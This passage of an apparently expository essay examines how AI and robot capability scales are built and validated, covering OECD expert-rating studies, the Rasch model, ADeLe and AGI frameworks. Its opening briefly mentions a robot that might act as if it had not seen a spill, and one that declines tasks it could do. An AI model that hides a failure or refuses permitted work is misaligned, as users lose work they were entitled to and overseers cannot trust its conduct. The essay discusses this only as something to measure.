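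Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also provide some evidence for recording tendencies separately. They predicted which questions language models would answer correctly on six existing benchmarks, first from 18 abilities that each question required and then with three tendencies added. Adding tendencies made the predictions more accurate for 10 of 12 models on benchmarks that the prediction program had not seen. The gain was small, 0.019 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and familiar benchmarks showed no clear gain. But the questions were ordinary exam and reasoning problems, and tendencies probably matter more when a robot can choose whether to clean up a spill or act as if it had not seen it.

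One objection to scoring self-knowledge separately is that people will look only at the capability level. A capable but reckless robot would then be sold as "level 5", with the warning in smaller print. Regulators can address this risk by setting a minimum for self-knowledge before anyone may use a robot unsupervised. The enterprise framework that separates an agent's capability from its permitted autonomy works in much the same way. The minimum can be higher for nursing than for folding laundry, which wouldn't be possible if a single level combined capability and self-knowledge.

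Refusal should not count towards a capability level. It is better reported as a test result against a named set of rules, alongside the rate of wrongly refused harmless requests. A and B would then have the same capability level. B's label would also show that, at its normal setting, B avoids 90% of its failures but declines 15% of the tasks it could do. A's label would show that A never declines, and whether it could tell which tasks it was going to fail.

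## How far do experts agree on levels?

To rate a robot, an expert has to interpret a level's descriptor, know what current robots can do, and decide whether the two match. Experts can disagree about any of these. The OECD gave no figures for disagreement over its robot scale, but it did for its earlier study of AI's reading and maths skills, *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023).

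### Fifteen experts and 113 questions

The study asked computer scientists whether AI could pass the Survey of Adult Skills, an OECD test for people aged 16 to 65. It has 57 literacy questions, on texts such as job adverts and emails, and 56 numeracy questions, on things like budgets, charts and maps.

In late 2021, 11 computer scientists had two weeks to go through all 113 questions online. For each one, they rated their confidence that AI could answer it (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) or chose "don't know". Ten days later they met online for four hours to discuss the results. In September 2022, four specialists in AI and mathematical reasoning also rated the numeracy questions.

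Nobody had built an AI system for this test, so the experts had to imagine one. The OECD told the first 11 to assume that a research team had a year, $1 million and current techniques. It asked them to imagine one system for all the literacy questions and another for all the numeracy questions.

The OECD's main method counted answers of 0% and 25% as "no" and 75% and 100% as "yes", and left out the uncertain answers. If most of the remaining experts said yes, the question counted as one that AI could answer. By this method, AI could answer 80% of the literacy questions and 66% of the numeracy questions. The OECD then converted the results into levels on the survey's scale for people. In literacy, AI performed close to an adult at level 3, which only 10% of adults exceed.

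The table shows how much the experts behind these results agreed. For comparison, two rows show roughly what to expect if every expert who answered yes or no had tossed a coin instead.

| | Literacy | Numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 11 | 15 |
| Questions | 57 | 56 |
| Questions with a simple majority | 54 | 53 |
| Questions with a two-thirds majority | 48 | 18 |
| The same, with coin tosses | 21 | 15 |
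| Average size of the majority | 78% | 62% |
| The same, with coin tosses | 64% | 61% |
| "Maybe" or "don't know" answers | 20% | 12% |

A simple majority means little, because an odd number of voters always produces one, so two-thirds majorities are more informative. The experts reached two-thirds majorities far more often than coin flips would in literacy, but hardly more often in numeracy.

Five of the 15 numeracy experts gave average ratings between 0% and 20%, and four gave averages between 80% and 100%, so the two groups' ratings largely cancelled each other out. The numeracy experts gave fewer "maybe" and "don't know" answers than the literacy raters, so low confidence doesn't explain the disagreement.

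Even the agreement on literacy was weaker than it looks, because the main method counts a hesitant answer of 75% as a full yes. When the OECD gave hesitant answers less weight, the number of questions with two-thirds agreement fell from 48 to 30 in literacy and from 18 to 3 in numeracy.

### The same question, different machines

The meetings showed that the experts had been rating different imaginary systems. A program can sometimes answer a literacy question by finding the passage worded most like the question. Some experts thought this "shallow" processing was good enough and rated AI highly. Others gave lower ratings because they thought a system able to do the whole test, and similar questions outside it, would have to work out what the text meant.

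One literacy question has a short newspaper article and two bar charts that rank ten countries. The test-taker has to find two countries whose values fall within a certain range, which requires reading a chart but not the article. The experts split evenly on whether AI could answer it. The optimists argued that a team could train a system on enough similar charts within the year and the $1 million budget. The pessimists replied that no general system could yet answer questions about text, charts and pictures, and that building one would take breakthroughs beyond what that budget could fund.

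The problem was worse in numeracy because the questions use more charts, tables, maps and photographs. One shows a salesperson's mileage log and asks how much the company owes her for her last trip. The answer is the miles multiplied by a rate, plus a fixed daily amount. One group of experts said that a team could train an existing system to read such tables. The other group agreed but rated AI lower on the question, because they doubted that a single system could answer all the questions.

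The designs the experts had in mind tended to match their ratings. One optimist proposed a collection of specialised programs, with another program to direct each question to one of them. An expert with middling ratings suggested combining more general components for language, images and problem solving. Some of the pessimists wanted one system trained on every kind of task, an approach still at an early stage. The OECD had told the experts to imagine a single system but had not settled what should count as one.

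Vasile Rus, a computer scientist at the University of Memphis, took part in a 2016 pilot and in this study. His average rating of AI's numeracy fell from 70% to 2% because he assumed a more general system the second time.

The OECD therefore rewrote the instructions for the four specialists. It described the skills the test measures, supplied nine example questions, and asked the specialists to outline a system that could do the whole test. It also replaced the $1 million budget with one on the scale of a major commercial project. The specialists found the task clear and had no trouble imagining a single system. But one still gave very low ratings, one gave mostly high ones, and the other two were in between.

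This time the experts' ratings differed because they were judging AI at different points in time. Research on AI and mathematics had sped up, and the three who gave middling or high ratings expected that a team starting then would succeed in less than a year. The one who gave the lowest ratings judged AI as it was that September. All four agreed that AI couldn't yet do the test but probably could within a year.

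A single confidence rating therefore combined three questions: whether a team could train a system for this one task, whether one system could do all the tasks, and whether it could do so today or after a year's work. The experts seem to have agreed on most of the answers, so asking the questions separately would probably have reduced the disagreement more than holding another meeting.

People rating robots face the same problem if one is thinking of the basic Gemini Robotics 2.5 and another is thinking of the version trained for Mercedes-Benz.

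### Three experts and four robots

Experts can also disagree about real robots. *Robotic capabilities framework* (Ianniello, Murray-Rust and colleagues, 2025) lists nine capabilities to help engineers, designers and workers discuss robots. Three robotics experts independently used the list to describe four commercial robots: Digit (a humanoid), SkyPod (which carries bins in warehouses), ANYmal (a four-legged inspection robot) and Stretch (which handles boxes).

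The experts mostly agreed that the robots worked towards goals set in advance and didn't learn while operating. But they interpreted some ordinary words differently. Asked whether ANYmal, a robot that walks around industrial sites, can "move", two experts answered yes and the third wrote "Unclear but probably not". "Move" came under the heading "interacting", and the third expert apparently counted movement only if the robot used it to interact.

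"Communicate" was also unclear. One expert counted the signal lights on ANYmal and SkyPod as communication, while others required more. Experts also interpreted "learn" differently. Some thought it relevant that engineers had used machine learning to build the robot, while others wanted to see it adapt during use. The OECD's level 5 requires robots to learn from experience, so a rater who took the first view could credit a robot with meeting this requirement even if it had learnt only in the laboratory.

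Some of the experts' disagreements were about facts. One expert, going by videos, thought SkyPod seemed to follow lines painted on the floor, while another said it had cameras and laser sensors. The manufacturer could have settled this question, which didn't depend on how the levels were defined.

Ianniello and colleagues suggest adding short practical prompts to explain what each word covers. They also see some value in the ambiguity, because it brings out people's assumptions for discussion. That is useful in a design workshop, where someone can ask what a colleague means by "move", but the reader of a published level can't ask.

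### What discussion and voting do to disagreement

Baret, Révai and colleagues, who wrote about collecting expert judgement for the OECD project, describe two basic ways to turn many opinions into one. The experts can talk until they reach a consensus, or they can answer separately and let someone else combine the answers mathematically.

Discussion lets experts share what they know, which helps in a field as large as AI, where perhaps only one person in the room has read about the system that can do a task. But it can also make a group more extreme or too confident, or lead people to suppress their doubts to keep the peace. A persuasive expert might win over the others without knowing more than they do.

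The Delphi method tries to keep the advantage of group judgement and avoid its dangers. Experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then change their own. This can continue for several rounds. Ipsos explains in its own Delphi study of AI and skills that the method is based on the premise that several experts together can judge what is coming better than one alone.

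An expert in a Delphi study might rate AI at 10% on a question, then learn that the group's average is 65% and move to 50%. The group is better informed if she moved because a colleague mentioned a system she hadn't heard of, but not if she just assumed that so many colleagues couldn't be wrong. The ratings are the same in both cases. Anonymity makes it easier for her to resist the pressure to conform, though she still sees a summary of the group's ratings. Delphi studies should therefore publish experts' reasons for changing their minds along with the final ratings.

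The OECD used a modified Delphi method for the adult test, replacing repeated anonymous rounds with a meeting. Afterwards the 11 experts could revise their survey answers, but none did. Baret and colleagues think this was partly because going through so many questions again would have taken too long. The experts had reached agreement in the discussion, and several had said how they would change their ratings, but the figures in the table come from before the meeting.

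Voting rules also hide disagreement, and they can change the result. On the hardest numeracy questions, AI scored 40% by the main method and 25% when hesitant answers counted for less. Those scores represent only two questions out of five and one out of four, because the test has just six numeracy questions at that level and the experts didn't reach a majority on every one.

A stricter rule for agreement among experts can even make AI look better. When the OECD required a two-thirds majority, AI's score on the hardest literacy questions rose from 70% to 86%. The score rose only because the rule removed three questions on which the experts were more divided, leaving AI with six out of seven instead of seven out of ten.

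Averaging has a different fault in that it can hide disagreement. If half the experts are certain that AI can answer a question and half are certain that it can't, the average is 50%, the same as if everyone were unsure. The OECD acknowledges that such an average can look like middling performance. A majority vote on the same question could give 100% or 0%, depending on one person. Publishing the number of experts who chose each answer would avoid both problems and take up very little space.

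### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose 11 experts each have a 70% chance of being right about a question. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. But if all 11 take their answer from the same paper, and the paper has a 70% chance of being right, the majority also has a 70% chance. They will all agree, but asking another hundred experts who rely on the same paper won't make the majority more likely to be right.

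Experts in the OECD's studies shared sources. Baret and colleagues found that the experts tended to base their judgements on benchmark results they knew. This is sensible, but an error in a well-known benchmark can mislead everyone who relies on it. Experts may also know less about benchmarks outside their own field. Specialists in language, for example, may not know how far computer vision has advanced, and so may underrate AI on any question with a picture.

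The 2016 pilot suggests that ignorance can even increase agreement. The average majority in numeracy was 74%, compared with 62% in the later study, although about half of the pilot's questions received at least three uncertain answers. The panel's ratings implied that AI could answer 80% of the numeracy questions in 2016, 14 percentage points more than in 2021. The OECD considers a real decline implausible. It suggests that the first panel, despite agreeing more, may have overestimated AI because there was little research on such problems, and that people find it easier to agree when there is less to know.

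Whether AI appears to be improving can depend on which experts are on the panel. On numeracy questions of level 3 difficulty, AI's score fell by 19 percentage points between the two full panels, but rose from 54% to 93% among the six experts who took part both times.

Adding more experts doesn't necessarily solve this. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) describes an attempt to recruit a larger panel to rate AI on 20 science questions from PISA, the OECD's test for 15-year-olds. The team approached 189 people, and 33 completed the survey. More than half of the experienced researchers offered €800 took part, compared with fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship.

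The larger panel was less confident in AI than a core panel of 12, by 5 percentage points on the easy questions and 11 on the hard ones. The OECD concluded that the small panel was robust and that extra experts didn't add value. However, the two panels weren't fully independent. Members of the core panel had recommended 13 of the 18 experienced researchers who completed the survey, and people may well recommend colleagues who think as they do. Judging by the chapter's author list, 12 of the 33 participants worked at the same university in Valencia as one of the core experts.

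The OECD also compared expert ratings with the performance of a real system. GPT-3.5, a language model from 2022, answered 12 of 16 science questions correctly. If an average confidence above 50% counts as a judgement that AI can answer the question, the experts' judgements matched GPT-3.5's results on 13 of the 16. The OECD took this as evidence that experts can assess AI correctly. But someone who knew nothing about AI could have matched 12 by saying yes to every question. The experts' ratings do contain more information than that, since the three mismatches were all on questions where the experts were fairly unsure (average ratings between 47% and 62%). Still, 16 questions are too few to show much.

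Experts also disagreed less about science than about numeracy. The standard deviation of their average ratings was between 14.5 and 17.3 percentage points in the literacy and science studies. In numeracy it was 35.1 for the 2021 panel and 24.0 for the four specialists. The new instructions may have contributed to the drop, but with only four people it could easily be due to chance.

The OECD found literacy easier to rate than numeracy, partly because researchers already had language systems and benchmarks for similar tasks, whereas the numeracy questions were unlike most problems they studied. This is a problem for the whole method, because the OECD now prefers direct test results and wants to use expert judgement where there are none, which is where experts know least. General-purpose robots are one of the larger areas without direct test results.

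The OECD published its capability scales in beta partly because it wanted to work further with researchers to develop a "firmer consensus". A firmer consensus would be an improvement if it came from clearer descriptors and better evidence, but much less of one if the same people simply got used to each other's views.

### How ratings and forecasts age

The OECD finished collecting its numeracy ratings in September 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later, before the study came out, so the report covered it in a separate box. The numeracy ratings were probably out of date within a year, judging by the specialists' forecast.

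The experts also made predictions for 2026. By majority vote, the 11 original panellists expected AI to be able to answer every question in both tests by then, and the four specialists expected the same for numeracy. This forecast looks broadly right. AI has gone far beyond the mathematics in the test, and models can now read charts and photographs, which was the harder part for the systems of 2021. Answering every question is a demanding standard, though. One of the lowest-rated questions in the pilot asks how many bottles are in a package that hides many of them, and a model that can do advanced mathematics might still miscount them.

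An earlier forecast for the same year was much worse. In 2016, three of the pilot's experts predicted that AI would be able to answer only 40% of the hardest numeracy questions by 2026, although the full panel thought that AI could already answer 75% of them. The three forecasters were the panel's most sceptical members, so the lower figure does not mean that the experts expected AI to get worse. The later panel had to predict only five years ahead instead of ten, and many researchers are used to predicting three to five years ahead for grant applications.

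The ratings on the OECD's newer scales have also begun to go out of date. The OECD finalised them in November 2024 and put problem solving at level 2. In October 2026, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, 2026). The next month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Alpöge had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

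The experts may still have been right in 2024, because they were rating the AI of that year and their ratings leave out "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o3. But anyone who reads the 2 as a description of today's AI will get a very misleading idea of the problems it can solve.

The proofs also don't settle what the new level should be, because well-informed experts could accept all of them and still disagree about the rating. The OECD based the original 2 on narrow planning programs. A strict rater could say that mathematics is another narrow job, with precise rules and a clear test of success, and that a proof is no evidence of the ethical judgement and common sense that the higher levels require. Another rater could reply that the new results came from general-purpose models that can also take on problems stated in everyday language, which was the old programs' main limitation. The second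 argument seems stronger, and would probably justify at least a 3.

Robots also got a 2 in November 2024, and that rating is much less out of date, because the best robots still struggle with reliability and with working alongside people. So two identical ratings from the same month can go out of date at very different speeds. The OECD could make this easier to see by printing beside each level its date, the newest system the raters considered, and how many raters would have chosen the level above or below.

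## Can a scale be validated without relying on consensus?

Experts who agree on a robot's level may all be wrong, so a scale also needs evidence that could contradict them. People who design exams have worked on this problem for much longer than people who rate AI have.

In the 1980s the American psychologist Samuel Messick argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, not of the test itself. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, later proposed setting out the whole argument that leads from a score to a decision and checking each step.

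Suppose a robot passes most level 3 tasks in a laboratory, and a care home wants to leave it unsupervised at night. The argument for doing so has four steps:

- The testers recorded the robot's successes and failures correctly.
- The robot would do about as well on other level 3 tasks.
- It would also do about as well in the care home, where the lights are off and residents wander about.
- A robot that does this well is safe enough to leave alone.

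If two experts watch the same trials and give the same marks, that supports the claim that the marks are correct. It says very little about the care home unless they have seen the robot work in one. A scale of capability therefore needs several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What to check | What would count against the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Whether the tasks cover everything in the descriptor | A test of "a wide range of environments" uses only kitchens |
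| Agreement | Whether separate raters give the same level | One rater gives a 2 and another a 4 |
| Fit | Whether success falls as the level of the tasks rises | Most robots do better at level 4 tasks than at level 3 tasks |
| Prediction | Whether the level predicts results on new tasks | The predictions are no better than guesses |

Validating a scale's content relies on some consensus, because experts have to judge it. But the order of its levels can be tested against performance. If most robots perform better on the level 4 tasks than on the level 3 tasks, the levels are in the wrong order, regardless of how many experts approved them.

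### How teachers' ratings became language levels

The Common European Framework of Reference for Languages, which the Council of Europe published in 2001, defines the levels familiar from language courses in Europe, from A1 for beginners to C2 for mastery. Like the OECD's scales, it consists of descriptors that experts wrote. But a Swiss project also used ratings of some 2,800 learners by almost 300 teachers to work out how difficult the descriptors were.

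In *Description and Assessment of Foreign Language Learning Proficiency*, North (1996) complained that single authors or small committees had written nearly all earlier language scales by intuition. If an author puts a descriptor at the wrong level, training raters to agree only makes them all repeat the mistake. North cited the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who argued in 1928 that the opinions of a scale's makers should not affect its values. Otherwise, the scale might be no more than "a description of the people who construct the scale".

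North began by breaking existing scales down sentence by sentence, which produced about 1,000 descriptors in each of the project's two years. In 32 workshops, teachers sorted descriptors into categories such as fluency and set aside any that were unclear or unhelpful. Teachers also sorted descriptors into low, middle and high piles, and North dropped those they placed inconsistently. *The empirical validity of the Common European Framework of Reference* notes that the descriptors that went forward were the ones teachers agreed on best. Consensus therefore still decided what entered the statistical analysis.

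Teachers then rated their own learners with questionnaires of 50 descriptors each, such as making simple purchases by saying what you want and asking the price. A rating of 0 meant that the task was beyond the learner, 2 that the learner could do it in normal circumstances, and 4 that it was clearly below the learner's level. Questionnaires for neighbouring levels shared some descriptors, called "anchor items", which let North place beginners' tasks and advanced tasks on the same scale even if no teacher had rated both.

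### The Rasch model

The method that North used to calculate the difficulties comes from the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In its simplest form, the model says that the chance of success depends only on the difference between a person's ability, θ, and a task's difficulty, b:

P = e^(θ − b) ÷ (1 + e^(θ − b))

A learner with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 0, 50% at difficulty 1, and 12% at difficulty 3. The curve has the same shape as the ability curve in the section on self-limitation, but here its steepness is the same for every task.

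That restriction makes it possible to compare the difficulty of two tasks without knowing how able the learners are. Suppose that, of 100 learners who can do only one of two tasks, 88 can order a coffee and 12 can dispute a hotel bill. The difference in difficulty is then the natural logarithm of 88 ÷ 12, or about 2. Abler learners are more likely to manage both tasks, but the expected ratio among those who manage only one stays the same. When the model fits, the steps on its scale are equal in the sense that each extra unit of difficulty divides the odds of success by about 2.7.

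North needed a more complicated version because the teachers chose from five ratings and some were stricter than others:

ln(Pₖ ÷ Pₖ₋₁) = θ − b − c − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the chance that a teacher gives rating k, c is the teacher's strictness, and τₖ is how much harder it is to get that rating than the one below. North estimated strictness by asking the teachers to rate video recordings of some of the same learners. According to the Council of Europe, differences in strictness between untrained judges can affect results almost as much as differences in the learners' ability.

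North also used the model to identify descriptors that did not belong on the scale. Reading descriptors behaved differently from those for speaking and listening, so North analysed them separately. Descriptors of sociocultural skills did not fit, perhaps because those skills are separate from language ability or because the wording was vague. Descriptors of telephoning and formal meetings did not fit either, and teachers rarely saw their learners do these things. A panel trying to reach agreement might have kept all of these descriptors.

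The descriptors' difficulties were fairly stable. North calculated the 1995 difficulties twice, once with some of them fixed at their 1994 values and once without, and the two sets had a correlation of 0.992. Some of that agreement was inevitable, because both calculations used the 1995 ratings and North had already removed eight descriptors whose difficulty had shifted. Later studies are better evidence. The correlation with the original difficulties was 0.899 in a project for the University of Basle and 0.83 in a study of people learning Finnish.

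This shows that many teachers, working separately, used the descriptors in a consistent order. It doesn't show that the learners could do what the descriptors described, because the main data were teachers' impressions, not test results. If teachers everywhere overestimated how hard it is to tell a joke in French, the model would put joke-telling too high. Berger (2016), in *Rating scales for assessing academic speaking*, describes a later Austrian project in which teachers also compared the descriptors with real student performances after the Rasch analysis.

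The model also can't determine where one level ends and the next begins. North found good reasons for ten levels, including almost equal intervals between them, but acknowledged that setting boundaries is always subjective. The published framework has six main levels. North also noted that nobody had yet established whether the scale was valid when people used it as one, the part of the validity argument that Messick and Kane cared about most.

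The evidence was weakest for the top level, C2. A questionnaire for very advanced learners produced too little data for a satisfactory analysis, and the study included very few C2 descriptors. The researchers wrote more afterwards to fill the gap, so even this unusually careful scale relied on expert judgement at the level with the fewest people to test.

A Rasch scale for robots would have further problems. The model assumes one kind of ability, so a robot that can cook but can't lay a table doesn't fit it, and there are not 2,800 different household robots to rate. The scale's values can also be expected to hold only for new subjects from the same statistical population. It is reasonable to assume that next year's French class will belong to that population, but much less reasonable to assume the same of new robots.

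### Rating the task with ADeLe

A newer method rates the tasks first, so it doesn't need a large population of AI systems. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) calls it ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels". A demand level is how much of an ability a task requires, regardless of which system or person attempts it.

Each of the 18 scales has a rubric. Eleven scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are volume, which reflects how long a competent person would need to answer the question, and atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared before. Each scale runs from 0 to "5+", with a description and three example questions for each level. A separate measure records how hard the answer is to guess,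 since multiple-choice questions are easier to get right by luck.

The OECD's metacognition scale came from similar work. Jiang Chen, who co-wrote it, is also an author of the ADeLe paper, as is Patrick Kyllonen, who co-wrote the OECD's problem-solving scale. ADeLe has separate scales for the three demands that Jiang Chen's thesis merged into one rating, which seems wise, since the separate ratings had made better predictions.

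A level is supposed to mean the same difficulty on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10 should be able to answer a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. Nobody gave the questions to thousands of people to check this, and an example from Zhou and colleagues casts doubt on it. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the question is where Sally will look for it. They suggest that this may be level 4 for understanding other minds, but most five-year-olds get it right.

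They also describe the scales as ratio scales, on which level 4 is twice as demanding as level 2. That is a much stronger claim than the OECD makes for its levels, and it depends on the same untested rule.

GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing 289,944 ratings. To see whether people would agree, five authors rated a sample of 900, three per question. They discussed large disagreements and settled small ones by majority vote.

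They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread expected if people chose at random:

r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings ÷ variance of random ratings)

With six possible levels, random ratings have a variance of about 2.9, so three ratings of 2, 3 and 3 give an r_WG of 0.89, while ratings of 2, 3 and 4 give 0.66. The authors' agreement averaged 0.83 before their discussion, which corresponds to a typical spread of about 0.7 of a level. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86.

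*Testing standards for AI-based scores in automated essay scoring* discusses comparing a program's agreement with people to people's agreement with one another. GPT-4o did well by that standard, although the two figures are not quite comparable because discussion among the human raters had already removed some of their errors. A bigger weakness is that these raters helped write the study and presumably knew what the rubrics were meant to capture, whereas other people might interpret the rubrics differently.

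### From demand levels to abilities

Once the questions were rated, Zhou and colleagues gave them to 15 language models and plotted each model's success rate against the demand level. To plot a curve for knowledge of natural science, they kept only questions on which no other demand was higher. Otherwise a model might fail a physics question because the arithmetic was too hard. They defined the model's ability as the demand level at which its chance of success is 50%.

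The largest Llama model tested had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the selected questions correctly. If the test had included many more level 5 questions, the percentage could have fallen below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3. An ability score therefore transfers between tests more easily than a percentage.

An ability score is also easy to misread. A score of 4 means that the system succeeds at about half of level 4 tasks, whereas the OECD requires robust and reliable performance at a level. On a curve as steep as the Rasch model's, a system with an ability of 4.3 would reach 95% success only on tasks below about level 1.4, and that lower figure would probably matter more to a care home.

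The scales help to explain why a model can get very different results on two tests of mathematical reasoning. A small DeepSeek model answered 90.5% of questions correctly on GSM8K but 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH. Its abilities on the scales for three kinds of reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical GSM8K questions demand levels of 0 to 2 on those scales, while hard OlymMATH questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5.

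Zhou and colleagues also checked whether each of the 20 benchmarks included a good range of difficulty in the ability it claimed to test and made few demands on other abilities. None did both. Scores on MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, depended partly on whether the model could find the right details in a patient's notes. A household test could have the same fault, for example if a robot failed to lay the table because it couldn't see the glasses.

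### Predicting new results

The last check is whether the demand levels predict which new questions a model will get right. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on the 18 demand levels, the guessing measure and the model's past results. They scored its predictions with the same measure used for the robot failure detectors, on which random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

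The program averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had not seen, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks it had not seen. Its predicted probabilities were close to the real success rates, with an average error of 2 percentage points on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks. A fine-tuned language model that read the questions themselves did equally well on familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new ones. It took about 300 hours to train on a graphics processor, while the simple program took four seconds on a laptop chip, not counting the time needed to produce the demand ratings.

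This is much better evidence than agreement alone. If the demand levels had been arbitrary, they could not have predicted results on tasks from outside the training data. But the fall from 0.84 to 0.75 shows that prediction gets harder as tasks become less familiar, which is when people most want it. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025, preprint) also reports that scores on unseen benchmarks fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, which included the most capable models in the study, and by only 0.01 to 0.06 for the others.

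The program's good predictions support the order of the levels, but not the claim that level 4 is twice level 2. The program was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. These trees split questions into those above and below some level, so they use only the order of the levels.

It is also unclear whether prediction requires all 18 scales. The preprint reports that six scales predicted about as well as the full set, which seems to conflict with the journal version's statement that no subset came close in predictive or explanatory power. Even if six are enough for today's benchmarks, the others might help explain failures or test later models.

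As with the language framework, there is least evidence for the highest levels. ADeLe has very few good questions at level 5 or above, and the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, answered 84% of all the questions correctly. To fit the curves, the authors assumed that every model would fail completely at level 20 and gave this imaginary point half the total weight. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* gives profiles for 21 models, and some of their scores are above the level of the hardest question. Those scores depend partly on the curve the authors chose. Measuring newer models properly would require harder questions.

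### Two lists of ten abilities

Google DeepMind's newer framework compares AI with people directly. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, list ten abilities:

- perception
- generation, which includes speech and movement
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning
- problem solving
- social cognition

One proposal is to test each ability with many tasks that developers have never seen and that an independent body has checked. A large sample of people would do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. The result would be a profile showing what share of the people a system beats at each ability. This profile would replace the single level in DeepMind's earlier "Levels of AGI", and the comparison group would change to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary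 school.

The profile shows a system's weaknesses, but it needs careful reading. Burnell and colleagues say that a system above the median on all ten abilities matches at least half of the sample, although most people in the sample would not meet that standard themselves. If the abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would meet it. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but still well below half.

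Estimating very high percentiles also requires a large sample, because among 200 people the 99th percentile depends on the top two scores. Burnell and colleagues therefore want every profile to show its uncertainty, and they warn that even scoring at the 99th percentile in everything would call for further scrutiny.

The framework is still mostly a plan. Its published profiles describe imaginary systems, and many of its tests do not exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five abilities with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. At least two of these, learning and metacognition, matter directly to the top level of the OECD's robot scale. Burnell and colleagues also accept that researchers still have to show how each ability relates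 to real work.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also uses ten abilities, but combines them into one score. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes the abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a widely used account of human intelligence, and adapts tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10% of the score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

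GPT-5 is now more than a year old, so its published score of 57% is a poor guide to current AI. Systems with very different abilities can also get the same total. A system with perfect scores in nine abilities and no long-term memory would get 90%, even though it might have to relearn its owner's name every day. A system that scored 90% in every ability would get the same total. Hendrycks and colleagues also publish the score for each ability, and say that storing long-term memories is a critical weakness of current systems.

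Even with equal weights, an ability's share of the total score depends on how the scale divides up abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues split memory into two components and merged two kinds of perception, memory would count for twice as much without any change in the AI. They chose equal weights to favour breadth, which is a reasonable aim, but an employer who wanted a bookkeeper would choose different weights.

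### Where expert judgement returns

All four methods still depend on experts, though for different decisions.

| | Abilities | Rubrics or tasks | Weights | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language framework | Experts chose categories, and the analysis removed some | Experts wrote descriptors, and teachers picked the clearest | The Rasch analysis put most skills on one scale | North chose the boundaries |
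| ADeLe | The authors chose 18 scales | The authors wrote rubrics, and GPT-4o applied them | None between scales | The authors defined the levels and chose 50% success |
| Burnell and colleagues | The authors chose ten from research on people | Test designers will choose tasks | Still open within each ability | None, but the comparison group sets the standard |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The authors chose ten from a theory of human intelligence | They adapted human tests | 10% each | A well-educated adult |

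The *ADELE technical blog* describes choosing a moderate set of abilities in advance instead of discovering them from data. Zhou and colleagues have a good reason for this, because a list chosen in advance stays the same when new models come out. Two statistical studies, only months apart, found different underlying abilities in language models, probably because they had tested different models. But somebody has to choose the list, and two teams that both started from human psychology produced different lists of ten abilities.

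Experts' choices are less worrying when later results can show that they were wrong. If ADeLe rated a set of puzzles as level 4 and weak models solved them easily, either the ratings would be wrong or there would be some other explanation, such as leaked answers. Researchers can't use test results to choose the weights until someone says what the total is for. If the purpose were to predict how well AI does office work, they could check how well different weights predict results from real offices. Cut-offs also depend on the purpose.

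### What robots still lack

None of these methods yet provides a validated scale for robots. ADeLe's first version covers only tasks in text, excludes robotics and does not fully cover navigation. Burnell and colleagues include control of a robot's movements in their list but leave out the details of touch, which matters a great deal for tasks such as picking up an egg.

The OECD's robot scale could still borrow ADeLe's method, because the scale's six dimensions already describe tasks and their surroundings. Raters could give each household job a demand level for each dimension, such as task complexity or uncertainty. They would also need scales for physical demands, such as weight, fragility and grip precision. Researchers could then check whether robots fail more often as the demands rise, and whether the ratings predict results in kitchens that weren't used to set them.

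The number of trials is a serious obstacle. If a robot spent five minutes on each of 16,108 tasks, as many as ADeLe has questions, it would need 56 days without a break, and someone would have to clean up and put everything back after each task. Gao and colleagues' larger set of tests, with 59 conditions, is a more realistic size. Simulation would be faster, but researchers would first have to show that simulated results predict real ones.

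Laboratories could start more cheaply with anchor items, like those that linked the language questionnaires. Every laboratory could include the same ten jobs, with the same cups, plates and towels, among its own tests. Two laboratories that tested different robots could then see whose other tasks were harder, provided at least one robot model did the shared jobs in both places.

Robots also need a comparison group. The OECD defines level 5 as equivalence with human ability, but few researchers have measured how often ordinary people drop a glass, misunderstand a vague request or put the pan away in the wrong cupboard. Testing a few hundred volunteers on the same jobs as the robots, in an unfamiliar kitchen, would give the top level a measured standard. The results would probably also show that people fail at some tasks experts had assumed were easy.
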